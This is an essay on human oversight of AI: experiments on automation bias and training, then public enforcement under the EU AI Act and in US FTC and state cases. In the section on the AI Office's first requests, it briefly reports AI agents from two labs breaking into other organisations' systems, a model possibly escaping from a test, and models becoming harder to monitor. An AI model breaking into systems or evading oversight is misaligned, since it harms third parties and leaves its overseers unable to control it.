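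The study randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting through videos and documents. It used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 26 minutes |

Both groups with GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it. The evidence that the overview itself did harm is weaker, because the gap between the two AI groups is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 22 points worse with the overview to 1 point better, so a large benefit looks very unlikely. The consultants had good reason to try, because their results affected their standing at the firm and possibly their bonuses.

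The overview did help on work that suited GPT-4. Another 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks. GPT-4 raised the quality of their answers by about 30% without the overview and 34% with it, a difference significant at the 5% level. The overview seems to have taught people to use the tool better, but not to recognise when it was failing. It may even have made them trust the tool more, although the experiment did not test this.

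Wrong recommendations were also more convincing when consultants had GPT-4. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than those without. A manager who reviews only the finished text would therefore have trouble catching the mistake.

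Current models could probably solve this particular task, so the percentages are weak evidence about consultants in 2026. It is still hard to know where a model fails, because the tasks it gets wrong change with each new version. The experiment is also the closest thing to a trial of trained against untrained professionals, because the consultants who saw the overview were chosen at random. But the training was brief and focused on using the tool well.

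#### Explanation and practice in schools

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether explaining ChatGPT's limits to people makes them less likely to accept its wrong answers. The participants were 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19. Nineteen of them read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a short general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong.

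The pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The rate was 48.7% among those who had read the full text and 55.9% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had read the full text also rejected more correct answers, 36.8% against 19.1%, and this difference was statistically significant. If both differences are as large as measured, the formula above implies that the text would reduce errors only where ChatGPT was wrong more than 71% of the time, which is too often for it to be worth using.

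The experiment had too few pupils to rule out a real benefit. The confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The pupils spent only 4.3 minutes on average reading the text, and they came from the 10 schools that agreed to take part out of 72 invited. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One of those texts warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot.

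Any such text can give only limited help with the puzzles, because a pupil more or less had to solve a puzzle to know that ChatGPT was wrong about it, and knowing how language models work does not help with solving it. The pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one from the four remaining options only 22 times (32%), when random guessing would have given 25%.

A longer, more practical course in France had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. They learned why fluent answers can be wrong and discussed common faults in chatbots' output. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt.

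Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually a small version of GPT-4o. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
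| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who took the workshop rejected more weak prompts without clearly rejecting more good ones, so they seem to have become more selective and not just more suspicious. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher final scores.

Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to one school's timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the workshop classes may have been better to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been weaker or less motivated. The test came only two days after the workshop and measured skills close to those the pupils had practised. The study is encouraging evidence about classroom behaviour, but it does not show whether the pupils would catch a false medical claim a year later.

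### Doctors with training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, more than most employees will ever receive. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

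Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, wrong advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

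The trained physicians still lost 14 points on average when given flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone in it was trained. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average, but made no difference if they would also have lost 14. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or go without it, then give both groups a mix of sound and flawed advice.

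Professional experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
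| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This result exaggerates the danger in a real clinic, because the AI was fictitious, its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and no patient's health depended on the ratings.

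Users can also make mistakes when an AI system fails to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the specialists' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A warning to double-check every suggestion would not have helped, since there was no suggestion to check. This study was small too, and its test set deliberately contained many AI errors.

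Other medical studies also suggest that experience helps people resist wrong AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* is more informative because it measures two errors in diagnosing ear infections, which are following wrong advice and keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. Each error has its own index, and a value above 1 means that the group tended to make that error. Medical students scored 1.4 on the first and 1.1 on the second, while doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9 and 0.68. The doctors' lower scores on both suggest that someone who knows the subject well can reduce one error without increasing the other.

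AI can mislead doctors in some cases and still help patients on balance. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths, but it came much closer to measuring harm than the experiments with planted errors did.

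### Help at the moment of decision

People may have forgotten their training by the time they meet a wrong answer. An alternative is to show them a warning on the screen while they work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. Each physician worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

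A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, shown to give the physicians realistic expectations from the start. The second was a number and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

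The result is promising because the cues helped people decide where to focus. But the physicians received both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models are wrong in the same way, a green light will make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. A hospital would have to test the rating on real mistakes before relying on it.

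Other aids to judgement, such as citations, can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When they had first answered wrongly and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% if it had one. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, 92% kept their own answer if the model gave no citation and 35% did if it gave one. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole gap. Physicians still seem to have taken a citation as a sign that the answer was correct, when they should have opened the source.

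Explanations have a similarly mixed record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits, such as better accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led people to trust the AI too much, with some studies reporting both. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites one account of the difference, that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the AI's output easier than accepting it blindly. For example, if a CV screener explains a low score with "limited relevant experience", a recruiter has nothing to check, whereas "no forklift licence found" lets her search the CV and see within seconds whether the tool missed the licence.

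Sánchez hypothesizes that ease of checking could also explain why AI helps more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the spot the software marked, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning.

Employers can also change the order of work. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes tools that show users how reliable the AI is from methods that make users weigh the evidence themselves. One such method has a recruiter record her own view of an applicant before she sees the AI's score. This makes it harder to adopt the tool's answer without thinking, but it takes time, and she may cling to her first impression. The Estonian pupils who thought longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that slowing people down does not by itself make them more discerning.

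Users also need to keep the skills they use to check the AI. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After AI support became routine, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which these doctors found a type of growth that can become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covers only the three months before and after the change, so a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, hospitals may need to schedule some work without AI so that their doctors remain able to oversee it.

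### What separates training that helped

These experiments differ in their participants, tasks and models, so any explanation of why some training worked is partly a guess. Most plausibly, people improve when they practise the judgement they will later make. The French pupils repeatedly predicted and judged a chatbot's answers. The Estonian pupils only read about the weaknesses of chatbots, and the consultants learned to use GPT-4 effectively, which is a different skill from noticing its mistakes. The 20-hour course for physicians did cover critical evaluation, but its effect is unknown because there was no untrained group for comparison.

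General knowledge of AI also seems to matter less than being able to check a particular answer. The ear-infection study suggests that experience in the subject or a reliable warning can make this possible. A recruiter who knows only that language models "hallucinate" can't tell whether a score of 43 is fair, but she could if she knew the job well, had the CV open and had learned that this tool often misreads foreign qualifications.

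This suggests that the supermarket chain should build its course around the tool it has bought. Recruiters could assess 50 past applications with the tool's scores, some of them deliberately wrong, and learn after each one whether they were right to follow or reject the score. The employer would count how often recruiters followed a wrong score and how often they rejected a correct one, then repeat the exercise some months later. It should not rely on asking staff whether they learned something. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT but made no better decisions, and Clerc and colleagues found that questionnaire answers did not reliably predict how pupils behaved.

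A large employer could produce the missing evidence at almost no cost. If it has 200 recruiters and can train only 100 this spring, it can choose the 100 at random and give all 200 the same test in the summer. Regulators could encourage this by accepting participation in such a trial as a measure that supports AI literacy. They could then use the results to decide which courses to recommend, which they currently lack the evidence to do.

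### Does human oversight blame the wrong person?

Critics argue that oversight duties make an individual answer for faults built into a system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that the AI Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. In their view, the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which it is used cause the bias. The economist Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." An organisation may buy a poor system and feel safe because a person signs off on each decision.

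The experiments support much of this criticism. When the AI suggested a wrong rating, three quarters of the ratings by moderately experienced radiologists were wrong. When most qualified people make the same mistake in the same situation, the mistake is predictable, and punishing individuals is unlikely to prevent it. The provider can reduce it for every user by making the system more accurate or adding a well-tested warning. Under the least-cost avoider principle, much of the responsibility should therefore lie with the provider.

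A lawyer can check in minutes whether an AI system has invented a citation, so a professional duty to do so is reasonable. But when software marks nothing on a scan, a radiologist has no comparably quick way to discover that it has missed a tumour. Howell's view that the risks come from inappropriate use and not from the models themselves is therefore too simple.

Dropping the oversight duty altogether would still be a mistake. Unlike the provider, a doctor can see when a patient's symptoms contradict the program's diagnosis. Users would also have less reason to check for such errors if they bore no responsibility. The duty can protect employees too, because it requires the employer to give overseers authority and support. For example, a recruiter who overrules the CV screener can point to the law if her manager complains that she is slowing down hiring.

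One alternative is institutional oversight, proposed by the researcher Ben Green and described in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and a democratic body would review and approve the decision. This would suit public agencies that decide on benefits or policing, but it would be very slow if every company that buys a CV screener needed such approval.

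A more modest reform would be to test the person and the system together. Before selling a system, the provider would have typical users work with it on cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong, then publish how often they reject its correct answers and accept its wrong ones. Strong and colleagues note that one of the FDA's guiding principles for medical AI already concerns the performance of the human–AI team. An inspector could verify such a test much more easily than a recruiter's awareness of her own bias, and the deployer could repeat it with its own staff.

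The deployer would still have to provide enough time for the checks. A three-minute check of each of the supermarket chain's 20,000 applications takes 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. If the chain budgets 100 hours, its recruiters have 18 seconds per application. They cannot read a CV properly in that time, however good their training, and whoever set the budget is mainly responsible for the errors they miss.

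## Public enforcement: detection, investigation and penalties

A supermarket chain that budgets 100 hours a year for checks that take 1,000 saves 900 hours of wages. It has little financial reason to budget more until it expects someone to notice and make it pay. Regulators and public prosecutors try to create that expectation by detecting violations, investigating them and imposing penalties.

### When a violation pays

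In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offending as a calculation. On his account, a firm that cares only about money breaks a rule when

gain from the violation > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a provider of a general-purpose AI model has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The EU AI Act caps its fine at 3% of turnover, or €300 million. If the regulator detects 5% of violations, the expected penalty is at most 0.05 × €300 million = €15 million. The provider would then profit from skipping a round of safety tests that costs €40 million, even though the maximum fine is more than seven times the saving.

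| Chance of detection | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Does the €40 million violation pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% of turnover (€300 million) | €15 million | Yes |
| 10% | 3% of turnover (€300 million) | €30 million | Yes |
| 5% | 6% of turnover (€600 million) | €30 million | Yes |
| 15% | 3% of turnover (€300 million) | €45 million | No |
| 5% | 9% of turnover (€900 million) | €45 million | No |

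Doubling the chance of detection and doubling the fine have the same effect in this formula, but better detection usually does more good. A regulator that finds a violation can stop it, whereas a larger fine does nothing for the victims of violations that nobody finds. Fines also have practical limits, because a firm can't pay more than it has and officials hesitate to ruin a company over missing tests. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of capture deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. Companies may weigh risks more carefully than individual offenders do, so his conclusion might apply to them only in part. Legislators still tend to raise fines first, since that takes one line in a statute, while better detection means paying inspectors every year.

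Even €15 million is probably an overestimate. If the regulator can prove only 60% of the violations it detects, and typically imposes a third of the maximum fine, the expected penalty falls to €3 million (0.05 × 0.6 × €100 million). Some fines also go unpaid. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

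However, being caught can cost a firm more than the fine. Suppose the invented provider earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU and the regulator takes its model off the market for three months. It would lose €500 million of sales, and some customers would not come back.

The formula describes firms that break rules deliberately. Many others break them because nobody there has read the law or because two departments each thought the other was responsible. The threat of a penalty does little to deter a firm that doesn't know it is doing anything wrong, and advice might be enough to bring it into compliance.

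### From advice to closure

A regulator who first contacts a firm seldom knows whether it is careless or dishonest. Immediate punishment may lead a careless but willing firm to hide things and hire lawyers, while a dishonest firm that receives only advice will carry on as before. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with advice and persuasion, then move to a warning, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally closure. The regulator escalates only when the firm fails to cooperate, and returns to milder measures once it cooperates.

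Advising employers before prosecuting them saves money and preserves goodwill. Suppose 100 employers misuse a CV screener, and the regulator spends €5,000 to advise each employer or €200,000 to prosecute one. Prosecuting them all would cost €20 million. If the regulator advises all 100 first, persuades 80 and prosecutes the other 20, it spends €4.5 million and still responds properly to every case.

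Advice works in this scheme partly because sanctions back it up. Employers take a friendly letter more seriously if they believe the sender has closed firms down before. New York City's "education-first" enforcement of its hiring law offered advice with little threat of sanctions, and employers seem to have realized this.

The approach also weakens deterrence. If a first violation only ever leads to advice, its expected penalty under the deterrence formula is zero, and a calculating firm will wait for that advice before it spends anything on compliance. This may be tolerable for a duty such as keeping records, which a firm can start late, but it is a poor way to deal with irreversible harm. A sensible regulator would therefore skip the lower steps when a violation has killed someone or was plainly deliberate.

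### What the AI Act allows regulators to fine

The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the kind of violation. Each maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* lists the maximums for banned practices and for breaches of provider and deployer duties, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the rest.

| Violation | Maximum fine |
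| --- | --- |
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking the other duties on AI systems, such as those on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving false or incomplete information to national authorities or assessment bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% |

With a turnover of €2 billion, the supermarket chain would today risk a fine of up to €140 million for using software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so until then nobody can fine the chain's supplier under them for training the CV screener on unrepresentative data.

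For a model provider with turnover below €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million is higher than 3% of turnover, so a start-up with sales of €20 million could in theory face a fine of three quarters of its annual sales. For violations in the first three rows, the Act instead caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two limits.

The Commission has announced no fine under the Act so far, and no national authority appears to have imposed one either.

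### How the AI Office can escalate

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models across the EU (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Providers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Its approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Those powers are:

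1. **Information request.** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The text in the European Commission's *Article 91* obliges it to state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
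3. **Corrective measures.** It can tell a provider to meet its obligations. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm such as a major cyberattack, it can also require the provider to reduce that risk.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it limit a model's availability in the EU or take it off the market.
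5. **Fine.** The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that it can fine a provider for ignoring an information request, answering it misleadingly or refusing access to a model, with the same 3% maximum as for any other violation. The equal maximum matters because a guilty provider would stay silent if the fine for doing so were much lower than the fine for the violation.

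Providers also have procedural protections. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that a structured dialogue normally precedes a corrective order. During it, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that lets providers access the case file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. These steps make a fine more likely to survive in court, but they also delay it, which weakens deterrence in an industry where companies replace their models within months.

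### The first requests

Reports differ on when the AI Office first used its powers and on how many companies it contacted. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He is well placed to know, as a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology. Some accounts put the requests in September, probably because articles such as Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) covered them on 1 September.

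The reported numbers differ because the Commission sent two sets of questions. According to Euractiv, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. A smaller, unnamed group that included some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. MLex, a news service on regulation, combined the two sets and reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions on safety, security and training.

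It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. Both were under scrutiny because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office, and that by mid-September the Commission had not said whether these two had received one. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent requests.

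The Commission questioned both companies again in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are more pointed than those of August, but they are still the lowest formal step of enforcement. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases", but it has not publicly ordered a recall or any other corrective measure.

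It is also legally unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the law does not apply to a model that escapes from a test. The counter-argument is that the Act obliges providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the companies' argument prevailed, the AI Office would lose its authority over dangerous tests of unreleased models, and providers would have an incentive to do their riskiest work before release.

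### Is the AI Office big enough?

The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, though the two figures may largely describe the same staff. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

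The AI Office unit's thirty-six staff oversee only a few dozen companies, whereas American workplace inspectors have thousands of workplaces each. A large provider therefore cannot expect the Office to overlook it. But the Office may look and still fail to find the problem, because its staff must judge some of the most complicated software in the world mostly from what the developers choose to write down.

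In November, Pour Demain and other groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That capacity is the more important request, because the Commission can already fine providers, but a provider risks little by giving a false answer that the Commission cannot check.

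Insiders can supply some of the missing information. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced a confidential channel for employees to report violations, a complaint form for the public, and a separate channel for firms that build products on another company's model. An engineer who knows that her employer skipped a test can quickly report something that the AI Office's own staff might not discover in a year.

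### The missing national authorities

According to the European Commission, the AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest, including most of the AI systems that people encounter at work or in public services. A CV screener from an independent software company, for example, would be supervised by a national authority.

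Many of these authorities are late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint them and name a single point of contact. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) cites a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank that found only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission their contact point by March 2026. Some countries may have had a working authority but failed to notify the Commission. Where a country has no authority, citizens have nowhere to send complaints, and the chance of detection is close to zero whatever the maximum fine.

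Governments have until December 2027 to prepare to enforce the high-risk duties, which have been postponed. They will need people who understand both software and the field where it is used, and such people are hard to hire on a civil servant's salary.

### Rite Aid and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and applies it to AI as it would to any other product.

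The FTC's most instructive AI case concerns Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the company had never properly tested the system's accuracy, had fed it blurry images from security cameras and phones, and had not kept track of false alarms. The system produced thousands of false alarms, disproportionately in shops in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods. One person's picture triggered more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Staff followed customers around, accused them in front of their families or called the police, and in one shop they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

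Under the settlement, Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for security for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithm it had developed from them. If it later used another automated system of this kind, it would have to test the system for accuracy and bias, tell people when it added them to a database, and investigate complaints. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and paid no fine.

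The deletion order is a stronger remedy than it looks because it takes away the gain in the deterrence formula, whereas a fine increases the penalty. A firm that expects to lose the algorithm has less to gain from building it illegally. The case also shows how slow and accidental enforcement can be. Rite Aid switched the system off in 2020 after the news agency Reuters had investigated it, eight years after the first shops began using it and more than three years before the FTC acted. The company closed its last shops in 2025, so no one can find out how well it would have complied with the order.

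The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It must first obtain an order, and then it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. The law requires this graduated enforcement, which has the drawback described above that a first violation costs a company little.

#### Later federal cases

The FTC's later cases have mostly been about false advertising. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. That December the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support the claim. In 2025 it pursued Workado, which promised 98% accuracy from a tool for detecting AI-written text that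 was 53% accurate in an independent test.

Cases over unsupported advertising claims are comparatively easy to detect and prove, because the advertisement is public and the company either has evidence for it or doesn't. These cases protect buyers from useless products, but they do less for people like Rite Aid's customers, who never saw an advertisement for the system that accused them.

The FTC has since become more cautious. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, but this was a study and did not accuse them of wrongdoing. In December 2025 it cancelled one of its AI Comply orders, against the writing tool Rytr, saying it unduly burdened innovation. The Rytr complaint was weak because the FTC had objected to what users might do with the tool, not to anything they had done. Still,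 firms that see a regulator withdraw an order will probably lower their estimate of the expected penalty.

### State attorneys general

Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue companies under the state's consumer protection and civil rights laws. Some attorneys general have been more active on AI than the federal government.

Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from Earnest, a student loan company, in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending software for bias. The software's inputs included the average default rate at an applicant's university, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires the company to test its models and report to the state. Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a program that summarises patients' records. The company claimed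 that the program made fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a figure the state considered probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but must now explain to customers how it calculates such figures.

State attorneys general have also acted against companies that make chatbots and image generators. In December 2025 several dozen of them wrote jointly to the big AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and asked for independent audits. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI over its treatment of children, and California ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent.

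These officials don't have to wait for an AI law, because false claims and discriminatory lending are illegal whether or not a company uses AI. Their penalties can be small for the largest developers, though. California's law on frontier models allows at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.01% of turnover for the invented provider with €10 billion. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $50,000, less than one engineer's salary. The law therefore has to deter such companies mainly through publicity, whistleblowers, and the effect of a proven violation on other lawsuits against them.

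### What inspections achieve in workplaces

This enforcement is too new and too rare for anyone to measure its effect on the harms of AI. The best evidence from other fields is on workplace safety, because two research designs used there come close to an experiment.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied random inspections in California and found that injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected firms. They found no detectable loss of jobs or sales at these firms, which were also no more likely to close. They valued the avoided injuries at roughly $355,000 per inspection, far more than an inspection costs. Their comparison probably understates the total effect of inspections, because uninspected firms knew they might be inspected later, and the comparison does not capture any care they took for that reason.

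The second design uses an arbitrary threshold. From 2009 the federal safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A factory with a penalty of $41,000 is much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first is likely to be named in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by Matthew Johnson, studied the effect on other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at the neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff than at the neighbours of those just below it, and the first group also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

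This is a large effect for a page of text, and AI regulators could readily copy the method. But the press release worked because an inspector had first found a violation to publicise. Local managers may also have learned from it that OSHA imposes large penalties. The handful of companies that make frontier models already follow each other's legal troubles closely, so publicity may change their expectations of penalties less. The thousands of employers that use hiring software are more like the factories in Johnson's study, because most of them have probably never heard of an employer that was penalised for misusing it.

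Regulators can also prevent more injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a federal OSHA programme that assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%, close to the Californian result. They then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries, and found that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many with the same number of inspections. A simpler rule, inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, would have done nearly as well.

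Targeting inspections at the riskiest firms leaves the others with less oversight. Suppose a regulator can make 100 inspections a year among 1,000 firms. If it chooses firms at random, each has a 10% chance of being inspected. If it instead devotes 70 of its inspections to the 200 riskiest firms, their chance rises to 35%, but the chance for the other 800 falls to less than 4%. Those 800 may grow careless once they realise this, and the regulator will be slow to notice because it has little data on them. A regulator should therefore keep a share of its inspections random, especially in a field as new as AI, where nobody yet knows which firms are risky.

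### Why AI violations are harder to see than unsafe machines

An inspector walking through a factory can see that a saw has no guard. If the saw injures someone, the injury has a date, a place and a victim who knows what happened, and the employer usually has to record it. OSHA's predictions depend on decades of such records.

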